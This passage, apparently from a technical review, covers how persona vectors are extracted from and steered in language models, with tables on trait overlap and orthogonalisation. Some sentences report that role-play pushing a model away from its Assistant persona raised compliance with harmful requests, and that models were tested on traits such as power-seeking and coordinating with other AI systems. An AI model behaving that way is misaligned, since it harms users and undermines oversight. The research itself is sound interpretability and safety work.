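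A network that tracks every combination of 40 possible speakers and 39 possible phones needs 1,559 numbers, since the 1,560 probabilities must sum to 1. If speaker and phone are independent, it needs only 39 numbers for the speaker and 38 for the phone, or 77 in total. Placing the two sets in orthogonal subspaces lets the network update one without changing the other. Shai and colleagues proved that the smaller representation loses no information if the factors are conditionally independent, meaning that each new token changes the probabilities for each factor separately.

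The theory was tested on small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Five hidden, unlabelled processes jointly determined each token in the data. Tracking every combination of their states would have taken 242 dimensions, but tracking each process separately would have taken only ten. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the activations, and the subspaces for the five processes were close to orthogonal.

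The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones, which links the factors and makes tracking them separately less accurate. The networks still compressed their activations to about ten dimensions early in training. With more noise, they later expanded into extra dimensions to recover the lost accuracy. Transformers seem to favour representing factors separately even when the factors aren't quite independent, at least in networks of this size on artificial data.

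Speech probably meets the condition only roughly. The same formants can belong to one vowel when a man speaks and a different vowel when a child does, so the probabilities for speaker and phone depend on each other once the formants are heard. But after a few seconds of speech, the network has good evidence about the speaker, so treating speaker and phone separately causes less error.

Independence can't be the whole explanation, because self-supervised models also use orthogonal subspaces for things that depend on each other. Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *[b] = [d]*, first showed that these models represent features of phones as directions. Subtracting the activation for "t" from the one for "d" gives a vector for voicing, the vibration of the vocal folds, and adding it to "p" gives something close to "b". Similar sums worked for 92% of the English cases they tested in WavLM, and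 for 93% in recordings from 95 other languages. By their fairly lenient standard, a sum worked if the result was more similar to the right phone than other phones usually are.

In *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces*, Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026) then found that a single frame also contains features of the phones before and after it. In the middle of "catch", for example, the activation for the vowel includes traces of both consonants. The voicing vectors for the previous, current and next phones are nearly orthogonal, so voicing in one phone can be distinguished from voicing in its neighbors. The activation shifts from one vector to another at the boundaries between phones.

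Neighbouring phones depend heavily on each other, since English allows "str" at the start of a word but not "rts". The models seem to represent them separately because mixing them up would make prediction worse. Choi and colleagues suggest that filling in hidden speech encourages this separation, because the sounds on either side help to identify the missing part, but they haven't tested this.

### What audiobooks leave untested

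Most of these experiments used LibriSpeech, a collection of English audiobook recordings. *Analyzing the relationships between pretraining language, phonetic, tonal, and speaker information* (Gubian, Krehan and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to wav2vec 2.0 models trained on English, French, Mandarin or Vietnamese, and tested them on those languages and Thai. Speaker and phone subspaces were largely orthogonal for every combination of model and test language, even when the model had not been trained on the test language.

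Three of the test languages are tonal, meaning that pitch distinguishes one word from another. Tone was less orthogonal to speaker than phones were, perhaps because a speaker's own pitch range affects both. The overlap between tone and phones was smallest in Mandarin, larger in Vietnamese and largest in Thai, and the statistical dependence between tones and phones in the recordings followed the same order. This fits the idea that independent factors become orthogonal, though three languages are too few to establish it.

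Part of the "speaker subspace" may describe the microphone or the room, as in the earlier speaker tests on audiobooks. All of the test recordings were also read speech, so the speakers didn't choose their words. In conversation, people choose what to say, and anger or excitement changes both their voice and their wording. Reading aloud removes most of these connections, so the recordings supply much of the independence that the theory needs. A language model's training text is more like conversation, where traits, wording and knowledge tend to go together.

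## How are persona directions found, and what do they capture?

Liu and colleagues found speaker directions by averaging audiobook recordings over many sentences, which left mostly the speaker's voice. Persona researchers have no such recordings, so they have a model answer the same questions in two opposite characters and subtract one set of activations from the other. The resulting direction captures whatever differs consistently between the answers, which includes persona but may include other things.

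### The contrastive recipe

Lambert traces the usual method, persona vectors, to work by Chen and colleagues in 2025. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, used it to find a direction for altruism in Qwen2.5-7B, a small model with 28 layers:

1. They described altruism in a sentence and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 50 moral dilemmas, on subjects such as giving to charity and helping coworkers.
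2. They combined every dilemma with five instructions to answer altruistically and five to answer selfishly, which gave 500 prompts.
3. Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, scored each answer for altruism from 0 to 100. They kept a pair of answers only if the altruistic one scored at least 50 and the selfish one scored less.
4. At each layer, they averaged Qwen's activations over all the tokens of an answer, so that each answer became a single list of numbers.
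5. They subtracted the average for the selfish answers from the average for the altruistic ones.

The last step is the difference in means. If n₊ answers show the trait, n₋ answers show its opposite, and each a is the average activation for one answer, the persona vector is

v = (1/n₊) Σ a⁺ − (1/n₋) Σ a⁻

For steering, researchers add a multiple of this vector at one layer:

a′ = a + βv

A positive β strengthens the trait, and a negative β is meant to weaken it. Because Sun and Zhang didn't scale v to length 1, a β of 1 moves the activation by the full average difference between the two kinds of answer. They steered at layer 20 and had the model play the dictator game, in which one player decides how much of $100 to give to another. The model gave $15 on average without steering and up to $55 with a β of 3. At more extreme settings, its reasoning stopped matching its choices, and it sometimes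 switched between English and Chinese.

Asking the same questions cancels most differences in topic, and using several instructions makes the vector depend less on how any one is worded. The judge removes answers in which the model ignored its instruction.

The details vary from paper to paper. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) covers 53 traits, with 40 questions each. *Neural Transparency* (2025) describes vectors from only 400 answers by a model with 3 billion parameters. Tests in *PERSONA* (2026) suggest that it matters little which model writes the opposing instructions.

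*Persona Non Grata* (2026) describes a more tightly controlled version. It uses 200 pairs of ready-made sentences for each Big Five trait, matched for length, topic and sentence structure, and takes the activation at the last token. To get low conscientiousness, the researchers reverse the direction for high conscientiousness. This assumes that a trait and its opposite lie on one line, which may be wrong. When Sun and Zhang steered strongly away from altruism, the model offered more money instead of less.

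The prompts also affect which version of a trait the vector captures. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) made vectors for an evil character from three kinds of text: dialogues, stories, and descriptions of what the character would do. Each vector made the model more evil in all three kinds of text, but by different amounts. The description vector raised the evil score by 21.5 points on a 100-point scale in dialogues and by 6.7 in stories.

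Moskvoretskii and colleagues also sorted the evil answers by motive. Few answers involved attacks out of wounded pride or harm in the name of an ideal, which the researchers attribute partly to their prompts. A vector labelled "evil" therefore captures the kinds of evil that the prompts elicited. Likewise, a vector for carelessness could capture a breezy tone, a tendency to make mistakes, or both.

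### A map of personas

Studying single traits doesn't show how a model's representations of whole characters are arranged. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) extended the method to 275 roles, including gamer, engineer, ghost and hive. They wrote five instructions for each role and paired each one with the same 240 questions, such as one about people who take credit for others' work. This gave 1,200 responses per role from each of three models.

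A judge marked whether each response played the role fully, partly or not at all. The researchers averaged the activations for full and partial role-play separately, so one role could produce two vectors. This gave between 377 and 463 role vectors per model. The researchers then ran PCA on these vectors, as Liu and colleagues did with speaker averages, to find the main directions along which roles vary.

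| Model | Components needed for 70% of the variance between roles | Some roles at one end of the main component | Some roles at the other end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 4 | bohemian, trickster, bard | engineer, analyst, researcher |
| Qwen 3 32B | 8 | bohemian, wanderer, trickster | evaluator, examiner, reviewer |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19 | ghost, hermit, wraith | interpreter, tutor, evaluator |

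So a few directions account for most of the differences between hundreds of roles, even though the models' activations have thousands of dimensions. But averaging each role's activations makes the space look simpler than it is, because it removes variation within the role. For example, a pirate might be blunt about money and sentimental about the sea, and the average would not capture that difference.

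The main component ordered the roles in nearly the same way in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. To interpret it, Lu and colleagues recorded each model's activations when it answered the questions as its normal self, the default Assistant. These activations lay almost at one end of the main component, next to those for evaluators and analysts, and nearer the middle of the other components.

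They then defined the Assistant Axis directly:

Assistant Axis = average activation of the default Assistant − average of the fully played role vectors

The directly defined Assistant direction had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the main component at the middle layer of each model. Lu and colleagues recommend the direct definition because the main component may not correspond to the Assistant in other models.

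Steering supports their interpretation. When Qwen was told to be an economist and asked where it came from, it replied that Alibaba had developed it. After the researchers steered it away from the Assistant, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose. Lu and colleagues also use the axis to keep a model in the Assistant persona, through activation capping, which prevents its activations from moving too far towards the other end.

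Lu and colleagues used 18,777 replies to real chat messages to measure how much the components of persona space matter in ordinary use. The components explained between 19.4% and 33.6% of the variance in the activations, depending on the model. They suggest that the rest reflects the content and syntax of the replies. But content may also account for some of the variance that the components explain, because it can vary along the same directions. For example, a reply full of code and a reply consoling someone may lie far apart in persona space even if the same character wrote both.

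### Did the axis exist before assistant training?

A base model has learned to continue text but has not yet been trained as an assistant. Lu and colleagues ran the role-play responses of the assistant version of Gemma 2 27B through the base version and repeated the analysis. The base version's three main components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with their counterparts in the assistant version.

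The base model therefore represents much the same differences between characters when it reads them. But both versions read the same text, so the text may account for much of the agreement. The test also doesn't show that the base model would write such characters unprompted.

A steering experiment gives better evidence. Lu and colleagues extracted the axis from assistant-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the base models while they completed phrases such as "My job is to". With steering towards the Assistant, more completions described the speaker as a therapist or consultant, and fewer gave the speaker a religious purpose. When the phrase was "I would describe myself as", more completions described the speaker as friendly, kind or helpful. Lu and colleagues conclude that the axis mostly comes from helpful human characters in the base model, and that later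 training adds the association with being an AI.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues traced individual traits back further, using saved copies of OLMo-3-7B from different points in training. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so the prompts described a character named Alex and asked what Alex would do. Usable persona vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, though not for every trait; a humour vector had barely emerged by the end. Vectors from these early copies could still steer the finished assistant.

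The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining, so about 95% of an early vector's length is perpendicular to the later one. The perpendicular part may represent another side of the same trait, or something unrelated that the trait score doesn't measure. Venkatesh and Kurapath raised the same problem when they found that quite different vectors could have similar effects on a trait. A vector that steers a trait successfully may therefore contain much besides that trait.

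### When the answers differ in skill as well

The recipe holds the questions constant but not the quality of the answers. Suppose researchers want a direction for formality and compare a formal engineer with a chatty amateur. The engineer's answers are 4 units more formal, but also 3 units more skilled. If formality and skill are at right angles, the difference in means is (4, 3), which has length 5. Dividing by 5 gives the direction (0.8, 0.6).

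This direction has a cosine of 0.8 with formality and 0.6 with skill, so a step of 5 along it raises formality by 4 units and skill by 3. The overlap with skill also distorts measurements. If two answers are equally formal but one shows 5 units more skill, its projection will be 3 units higher, and a monitor would falsely detect a change of persona.

More data won't help, because the average settles on the same (4, 3). The judge may make the problem worse. If it rates answers with mistakes as more careless, filtering for careless answers will keep those with the most mistakes. Researchers could subtract the skill part and keep (4, 0). To do that, they would first need to measure a skill direction from answers that differ in skill but not in formality, and even that direction would describe the model's performance rather than its capability.

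Sometimes the definition of a trait includes skill. Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, had Llama 3.3 70B fill in a 50-item Big Five questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters. The openness items include "I am quick to understand things" and "I have a rich vocabulary", and the conscientiousness items include "I am exacting in my work". Even a direction that predicted these scores perfectly would partly capture ability.

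The roles in Lu and colleagues' study give some reason to suspect the same of the Assistant Axis. Evaluators, analysts and engineers, whose jobs all demand careful and accurate work, cluster near the Assistant. The fool is among the roles least similar to the default Assistant in Gemma and Llama, and so is the procrastinator in Llama. When Lu and colleagues repeated their analysis with 240 traits instead of roles, conscientious and methodical lay towards the Assistant end of the main component, and flippant and impulsive towards the other end.

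But the far end of the main role component contains bards, prophets and ghosts, roles that are theatrical rather than incompetent. Amateurs, fools and procrastinators cluster on the second component instead. In Gemma, the amateur is at the opposite end from the theorist and the perfectionist, which looks like a difference in skill. In Qwen and Llama, the roles opposite the amateur are mostly swarms, hives and other collective minds, so Lu and colleagues interpret that component as running from collective to individual.

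The names of roles are also poor evidence about skill. Most of the questions asked for opinions and attitudes, so a model playing an engineer had little chance to outperform one playing a fool. Their answers could differ in vocabulary and tone rather than skill. A better test would give every role the same problems with known answers, then check whether accuracy rises along the axis. If roles with equal accuracy still spread out along it, the axis must capture something besides skill.

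The axis may also partly reflect the kind of task. Lu and colleagues simulated long conversations and used a numerical summary of each user message to predict where the model's next reply would fall on the axis. The summaries explained 53% to 77% of the variance in the replies' positions. Coding questions and practical requests kept the model near the Assistant end, while emotional disclosures and questions about its inner life moved it away.

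Lu and colleagues interpret this as the persona drifting, but some of it could be the difference between writing code and offering comfort. They have separate evidence that the axis contains information about character. They gave Qwen a role and an unrelated question, then made a harmful request. The further the first reply lay from the Assistant end of the axis, the more often the model complied, with a correlation of roughly 0.4 to 0.5.

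### Does a direction keep its meaning when the persona changes?

The two-number example assumes that formality and skill stay at the same angle whichever character the model plays. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) tested a similar assumption with political personas. They told Llama 3.1 8B to respond as a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican and recorded its activations for 9,493 common words. For each persona, they computed new directions for 33 contrasts, such as good–bad and liberal–conservative.

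With no persona, a word's position on the liberal–conservative direction was almost uncorrelated with its position on the good–bad direction (0.02). Words nearer "liberal" were also nearer "good" under the liberal persona (0.75), as were words nearer "conservative" under the conservative persona (0.79). Seven other models changed in similar ways.

Kozlowski and colleagues also trained truth probes on uncontroversial statements, with no persona, and applied them to disputed political claims. The probes' ratings shifted with the persona's politics. In the experiment by Mallen and colleagues, by contrast, probes trained on Alice's prompts mostly tracked the right answer on Bob's. The results may differ because Bob's errors were on questions such as sums, where the model could compute a clear answer. On disputed claims, the model may have no equally firm answer of its own for a probe to detect.

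A persona can therefore change how other directions relate to one another, as well as move an activation along a fixed direction. If arithmetic behaves like good and bad, a cosine between persona and arithmetic measured in the default Assistant may not hold for the careless schoolboy. But we shouldn't assume that arithmetic behaves this way, because 27 + 35 has one correct answer, whereas whether a word is good is a matter of opinion.

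### Which layers carry persona?

Studies disagree about how early a network represents persona, partly because they look for different things.

| Study | What the researchers looked for | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Harada and Hamada | Which Big Five trait a questionnaire item describes | From about 20% of the way through the network |
| *DPN-LE* | Separation between high and low levels of a trait | From layer 12 in Llama-3-8B and layer 14 in Qwen2.5-7B, growing clearer later |
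| Kozlowski and colleagues | Links between concepts that fit a political persona | After the halfway point |
| Cintas and colleagues | Separation between statements that match a persona and ones that don't | Mostly in the final third |

Harada and Hamada (2026) suggest in *Psychological Concept Neurons* that recognising a trait in a description requires less processing than acting it out, and so can happen earlier. This fits the work of Kozlowski and colleagues, who instructed the model to take on a persona. But this explanation doesn't fully account for the late separation that Cintas, Rateike and colleagues (2025) report in *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs*, because their models also only read statements.

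How separation is measured probably matters too. Cintas and colleagues and *DPN-LE* (2026) both use PCA, which finds the directions along which activations vary most, and both find that the separation grows with depth. A trained probe, such as Harada and Hamada's, can pick out a direction along which activations vary only a little.

Persona vectors change from layer to layer. *Steering at the Source* (2026) reports that they shift abruptly at about layer 14 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 in Qwen2.5-7B, then stay similar through the final layer. Llama's activations for general text don't shift abruptly, so the change seems specific to persona.

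Researchers usually steer a model at a layer in the middle or somewhat later. *Persona Matters* (2026) uses a layer about halfway through for every trait. Lambert describes trying the layers and keeping the one where steering has the largest effect. This procedure selects for control of the trait, but steering at a layer that strongly controls persona may also strongly affect other things.

### Reading a trait and steering it

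A direction that measures a trait well can still be poor at changing it. Frising and Balcells used descriptions of their 406 characters as prompts and fitted linear regressions to predict each trait score from the activations. The directions from the last token of the prompt cleanly separated adjectives for opposite ends of each trait, such as words for outgoing and withdrawn people, and did so best in the middle and late layers.

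They then tried to steer the model's extraversion. The model had to choose the five statements that suited it best from five outgoing and five reserved ones. The directions from the last token didn't steer these choices reliably, even though they had worked well for reading the adjectives. Directions from the average over the whole prompt moved the model from reserved choices to outgoing ones. But they had little visible effect on open-ended answers, and none on the choices once the prompt described an outgoing character.

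Frising and Balcells also tested the directions along which activations varied most. These weren't useful for steering and were nearly at right angles to the directions that predicted the traits at the last token, so a direction can account for a lot of variance and still have little to do with personality.

The gap between reading and steering exists partly because a direction that reads a trait well has to cancel interference from other features. Suppose the first number in an activation is the trait plus the topic, and the second is the topic alone. If the trait is 2 and the topic is 3, the activation is (5, 3). Subtracting the second number from the first recovers the trait exactly, so the best reading direction is (1, −1), before scaling to length 1.

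Adding that direction gives (6, 2), from which later layers would compute a trait of 4 and a topic of 2, so the topic changes as well as the trait. Raising only the trait by 1 gives (6, 3), so the right steering direction is (1, 0). The difference in means would find (1, 0) if both sets of answers covered the same topics. Regression tends to find the direction that better predicts the trait, while the difference in means shows how the activations change with the trait. This can't fully explain Frising and Balcells's results, because their successful steering directions also came from regression.

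Later layers may also make little use of what a probe can read. Harada and Hamada gave models 60 questionnaire statements and asked which Big Five trait each described. They then raised the activity of units linked to one trait and lowered the activity of units linked to another. For some traits, this changed the reading of a probe on the altered layer to the intended trait more than 80% of the time. The model's own answer, which depended on the later layers too, changed at most about half the time, and sometimes to a trait they had not targeted.

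A direction can also control a narrower behaviour than its label suggests. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) concerns models that give advice and sometimes should challenge the user. Steering one model away from sycophancy raised the rate of warranted challenges from 16% to only 20%. A direction built from examples of constructive disagreement raised it to 39%, though unwarranted challenges also rose, from 1% to 5%. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) reports that adding a direction for warmth changed a model's tone but did not consistently make it commit to helping anyone.

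Sun and Zhang found a sharper conflict between tone and behaviour when they steered Qwen2.5-7B towards forgiveness. In one game, the model decided how much money to entrust to a partner who had betrayed it. With stronger steering, it produced more text about rebuilding trust and the judge rated it as more forgiving, but it sent less money. Because the recipe uses the same kind of judge to select the answers that produce the vector, the vector may have captured how forgiving people talk more than how they act.

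## Are persona directions independent of each other and of reasoning?

The direction for one trait often overlaps with the directions for others. *PERSONA* compares ten vectors in Qwen2.5-7B, one for each end of each Big Five trait. The cosine similarity is 0.60 between nervous and careless, 0.64 between outgoing and careless, and 0.75 between calm and dependable. Two random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions nearly always have a cosine within 0.05 of zero. The researchers still call their vectors approximately orthogonal, and they attribute the overlaps to stereotypes in the training text, such as calm people being reliable.

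Separating two traits should be easier than separating a trait from a capability, because a judge can score both traits in the same answer. If steering can't make a model more nervous without also making it more careless, it is unlikely to change the model's carelessness without also changing its accuracy at arithmetic.

Other studies also find that trait directions overlap. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (Hoppe, Khachaturov et al., 2026) trained a separate classifier for each Big Five trait in Llama-3-8B and found a strong overlap between extraversion and openness. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (Bhandari, Fay et al., 2025) ran PCA on the five trait directions in each of four models and found that three dimensions accounted for 93% to 96% of the variation. If the five directions were orthogonal and equally long, three dimensions would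 account for only 60%, or 75% after subtracting the average direction.

In Llama 3.3 70B, however, Frising and Balcells found trait directions that were nearly orthogonal. Their method may explain part of the difference. Suppose extraversion and openness have separate axes in a model, but a character who scores one point higher on either trait also scores 0.6 points higher on the other. The difference in means gives the directions (1, 0.6) for extraversion and (0.6, 1) for openness, with a cosine of 0.88. Frising and Balcells used linear regression, which can predict each trait from its own axis and so gives (1, 0) and (0, 1), with a cosine of 0.

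Noise may also have made their directions less similar. They averaged the activations of all characters with the same trait score, which left at most 41 data points per trait to fit thousands of numbers. The cosine between two trait directions therefore depends on both the model and how researchers computed the directions.

### What happens when researchers remove the overlap?

Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, tested whether removing the overlap also removes the side effects. They computed Big Five directions from texts labelled high or low on each trait, then prepared them in six ways. The table's last column gives the largest absolute cosine that remained between any two directions in Llama-3-8B.

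| Preparation | What it does | Largest remaining cosine |
|---|---|---|
| None | Keeps the original directions | not reported |
| Soft whitening | Meant to shrink all overlaps without removing them | 0 |
| Greedy | Takes the directions in order and removes from each its overlap with the earlier ones | 0 |
| Selective | Removes an overlap only if the cosine is above 0.5 | 0.47 |
| Soft projection | Removes half of an overlap if the cosine is above 0.5 | 0.53 |
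| Full orthogonalisation | Turns all the directions away from each other at once | 0 |

Full orthogonalisation replaces the directions D with D′ = G^(−1/2) D, where G is the matrix of cosines between them. This treats all five traits alike, whereas the result of the greedy method depends on their order. Soft whitening also removed the overlap completely and gave almost the same results as full orthogonalisation.

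The researchers steered Llama-3-8B and Ministral-8B up and down on each trait while the models answered questions from a Big Five questionnaire. GPT-4o-mini rated the answers on all five traits from 1 to 5. The effect of steering is the average rating when steered up minus the average when steered down, so it can't exceed 4. These are the results for Llama-3-8B:

| Steered trait | Effect on that trait, original | Largest effect on another trait, original | Effect on that trait, orthogonal | Largest effect on another trait, orthogonal |
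|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.1 | −3.5 (neuroticism) | 2.9 | −3.0 (neuroticism) |
| Conscientiousness | 2.9 | −2.9 (neuroticism) | 2.9 | 2.6 (agreeableness) |
| Extraversion | 3.0 | −3.1 (neuroticism) | 3.0 | −2.5 (neuroticism) |
| Agreeableness | 3.3 | 2.8 (conscientiousness) | 3.7 | −3.1 (neuroticism) |
| Neuroticism | 3.1 | −3.1 (agreeableness) | 3.2 | −3.1 (agreeableness) |

With the original directions, steering openness changed neuroticism more than it changed openness. Averaged over the five traits, the largest side effect was as big as the intended effect, at 3.1 points each. Full orthogonalisation reduced the average side effect only to 2.9. In Ministral-8B, the side effect fell from 2.6 to 2.2, while the intended effect stayed at about 2.4. Steering neuroticism in that model hardly affected neuroticism but changed extraversion by more than a point.

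Steering towards openness also made the models more agreeable, conscientious and extraverted, and less neurotic. Bhandari and colleagues suggest that steering moves the model along a broader social axis instead of changing a single trait. The judge may also have contributed to these shifts, since an answer that sounds cheerful and capable could earn good ratings on every trait. Each figure seems to average only eight to ten answers, so small differences between figures mean little.

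Fluency was lower with all five altered sets of directions. For extraversion, the judge's fluency rating fell from 4.9 to 3.8 for upward steering and from 4.3 to 3.6 for downward steering. The researchers conclude that orthogonalisation removes shared components that the model needs for fluent writing. But they took the original ratings from their earlier study, so other differences between the two experiments may account for some of the drop. For openness, the milder methods reduced fluency about as much as full orthogonalisation did, which also suggests that the loss of shared components doesn't fully explain the drop.

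With the greedy method, steering Llama-3-8B towards conscientiousness lowered its conscientiousness score by 3.0 points, and steering it towards extraversion lowered its extraversion score by 3.1. The researchers attribute this to the order in which the method processed the traits. A simpler possibility is that the software reversed some of the directions, because standard routines for this calculation can return a vector with its sign flipped.

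### Why can orthogonal directions still have linked effects?

Full orthogonalisation makes the new directions orthogonal to each other, but not to the original ones. Suppose the original directions for extraversion and calmness have a cosine of 0.6, an angle of about 53 degrees. Turning each one outwards by about 18 degrees makes them orthogonal. The new extraversion direction is then about 72 degrees from the original calmness direction, a cosine of 0.32. If later layers respond to the original calmness direction, steering along the new extraversion direction will still make the model calmer.

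One result from the selective method, which completely removes a trait's overlap with another direction, fits this explanation. The method changed extraversion the most. Steering extraversion in Llama-3-8B then raised it by 2.8 points and changed neuroticism by only 0.1, whereas the original directions lowered neuroticism by 3.1. But the steering also lowered conscientiousness by 1.8, and in Ministral-8B it still lowered neuroticism by 2.1.

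Later layers can also combine directions that are orthogonal in the layer where researchers steer. Suppose an activation in that layer is (x, y), and a unit in a later layer makes the text sound calmer by max(0, x + y − 4). At (3, 1), the unit's output is 0, and adding 2 to either number raises it to 2, so steering in either of two orthogonal directions has the same side effect. At (1, 1), adding 2 to either number leaves the output at 0. Because the later layer is nonlinear, the side effect depends on the starting point, and no fixed correction to the directions can remove it in every case. Measures of overlap within one layer, including the cumulative residual variance used for speech, can't detect this.

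The text a model generates can also link traits, because each new token depends on the ones before it. If steering produces an outgoing first sentence, the rest of the answer will tend to show the other traits that usually go with being outgoing in the training text, and changing the directions doesn't remove that association.

### Are the side effects small or predictable?

*PERSONA* found much smaller side effects from steering. It steered Qwen2.5-7B with the nervous vector alone and scored traits from 0 to 100. At twice the normal strength, nervousness rose from 13.0 to 96.8 and carelessness from 2.8 to 18.2, so the increase in carelessness was 18% as large as the increase in nervousness.

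The nervous vector raised carelessness by only 7.7 points, less than its cosine of 0.60 with the careless vector would suggest. If the two vectors are equally long, adding the nervous vector moves the activation 60% as far along the careless direction as adding the careless vector does. The careless vector raised carelessness by 81 points at normal strength, so a proportional effect would be about 49 points. Carelessness may rise steeply only once the activation has moved far enough in that direction. Cosines seem to be a poor guide to side effects, which can be large when the cosine is zero and small when it is 0.60.

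The researchers also added the inventive and nervous vectors together. Separately, these raised carelessness by 0.7 and 7.7 points, and together they raised it by 8.4, exactly the sum. If side effects always added up like this, researchers could predict them and cancel them with other vectors. But this was a single test with small effects, and nonlinear systems often behave almost linearly under small changes.

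In a third test, the researchers kept the outgoing vector at a fixed strength and varied the compassionate one. At layer 20, agreeableness rose from 85.3 to 98.4 and extraversion from 84.2 to 86.1. They take this as evidence that the two vectors are causally independent. But extraversion rose about 15% as much as agreeableness, almost the same proportion as for nervous and careless, a pair they chose because the vectors overlap. Agreeableness also started close to its maximum, so the test covered only a small part of the scale.

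These results don't necessarily contradict those of Bhandari and colleagues, who reported the largest effect on any of four other traits, whereas each *PERSONA* test measured the effect on only one. Some side effects also extended beyond personality. The inventive vector raised the share of harmful requests that produced an unsafe answer from 25.3% to 29.8%, and the vector for the opposite trait, consistent, lowered it to 20.5%.

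### Combining several traits

Hoppe and colleagues reduced interference by training their trait classifiers one after another. They trained the first on ordinary activations, and each later one on a mixture of ordinary activations and activations steered by random amounts along the earlier directions. The random shifts are unrelated to the new trait, so the classifier learns to ignore them. The resulting directions overlapped much less.

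They tested the method by trying to raise extraversion and neuroticism and lower agreeableness simultaneously. Perplexity, a measure of how hard the text is for a language model to predict, gives a rough check on the text's quality.

| Directions | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Agreeableness | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 3.50 | 2.88 | 4.00 | 9.95 |
| Trained separately | 3.62 | 3.10 | 3.61 | 27.16 |
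| Trained in sequence | 4.20 | 4.10 | 2.62 | 14.54 |
| Trained in sequence, random layers | 3.30 | 2.92 | 3.83 | 14.79 |

This target was fairly demanding, because steering towards extraversion lowered neuroticism in Bhandari and colleagues' tests. Sequential training clearly helped, although the choice of layer mattered just as much. But reaching an unusual combination doesn't require independent directions, because steering more strongly towards neuroticism can offset the drop caused by raising extraversion. The comparison also omits openness and conscientiousness, which were supposed to stay the same, and each answer was a single short sentence.

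Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, took another approach, mostly with Llama 2 7B Chat. They kept the original directions and changed the coordinates used to describe an activation. For example, the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have a cosine of 0.6. The activation (2.2, 1.6) is 1 times the first plus 2 times the second, so its new coordinates are 1 and 2. Researchers can then set either coordinate to a chosen value without changing the other.

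Setting the first coordinate to 3 gives the activation (4.2, 1.6) and leaves the second coordinate at 2. But the projection on the second direction rises from 2.6 to 3.8. If later layers use that projection, the second trait will change anyway.

The researchers tested the method on multiple-choice questions about traits such as seeking power and coordinating with other AI systems, whose directions had a cosine similarity of 0.87. They measured sensitivity, which is how much one trait's score varies as the steering on another changes, so lower is better. For strongly overlapping pairs, sensitivity averaged 1.51 when they added the vectors and 0.83 with the new method.

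Much of the gain came from setting each trait to a target value instead of adding a fixed amount. Without the new coordinates, setting the values in turn gave a sensitivity of 0.98 for the trait set first and 0.36 for the one set last. Their average, 0.67, is lower than 0.83. The main benefit of orthogonalising was that the order in which the traits were set no longer mattered.

Warmth and sycophancy were harder to separate. Each score below is the percentage of questions on which the model favoured the answer showing the trait.

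| Steering | Sycophancy | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 61.5 |
| Less sycophancy | 46.0 | 26.5 |
| Less sycophancy and more warmth, vectors added | 51.5 | 30.0 |
| Less sycophancy and more warmth, new method | 51.5 | 43.0 |

The new method recovered some of the lost warmth, but the model was still much less warm than before. Very few activations from the training examples were warm without being sycophantic, and changing the coordinates can't add more of them. Ogasawara and colleagues think some examples meant to show only one trait also showed the other.

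Adding vectors also assumes that a combination of traits contains nothing beyond the separate traits. Zai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions*, tested this with eight psychological functions, such as introverted thinking and extroverted intuition. They computed a joint direction from characters who scored high on two functions, then measured how much of it the two functions' separate directions could reproduce. For a joint direction of length 1, the part they could not reproduce had an average length of 0.38 in Llama-3.1-8B, 0.35 in Qwen3-8B and 0.19 in Gemma-3-4B. When directions for two unrelated functions were used instead, the lengths were 0.77, 0.77 and 0.38, respectively.

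The separate directions account for most of a joint one. The remainder could be specific to the combination or could be noise, since each direction came from only ten high-scoring and ten low-scoring characters. Even the directions for unrelated functions accounted for much more of the joint direction than random vectors, which left a length of 1.00, so all these directions seem to share a common component. Zai and colleagues caution that the Jungian scheme lacks the scientific support of the Big Five. They did not test whether adding the separate vectors steers a model as well as the joint one.

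### Is personality orthogonal to reasoning?

Wang (2025) claims in *The Geometry of Persona* that personality occupies a different subspace from reasoning, and that researchers can therefore add or remove it like a plug-in without affecting intelligence. The experiments used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model with 24 layers.

Wang trained an encoder on top of this model by freezing its first 20 layers and adjusting the last four. The encoder received three random sentences from a character and learned to recognise other sentences by the same character. It also learned to predict the character's Big Five scores, which another language model had supplied. The training loss was

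L = L_identity + λ₁ · L_traits + λ₂ · ‖WᵀW − I‖²

where W contains the five directions used to predict the traits. The last term is zero only when those directions are orthogonal and have length 1. Training therefore pushed the trait directions apart, so their orthogonality is not a discovery about the model. No term in the loss involves reasoning.

The main evidence for separation is a t-SNE plot of 1,000 character embeddings, coloured by openness. Characters with similar openness scores lie near each other. This suggests that the encoder learned something about openness, but the plot contains no activations from reasoning tasks, so it can't show whether personality and reasoning are separate. The paper also states that steering causes negligible loss on tests of general intelligence, but it reports no scores from those tests.

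The paper's figure of about 99% accuracy in predicting traits is also misleading. It comes from a mean squared error of 0.0113 on a scale from 0 to 1, which means predictions were typically off by about 0.11. Whether an error of that size is good depends on how much the characters' scores differ, because if most scores were close together, always guessing the average would also give a small error.

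Wang found that adding a villain vector at layers 14 to 16 made the model more villainous without making its text incoherent. But a model can write fluently and still make arithmetic errors, so this result doesn't show that steering leaves reasoning intact. Wang acknowledges that the findings may not hold for much larger models.

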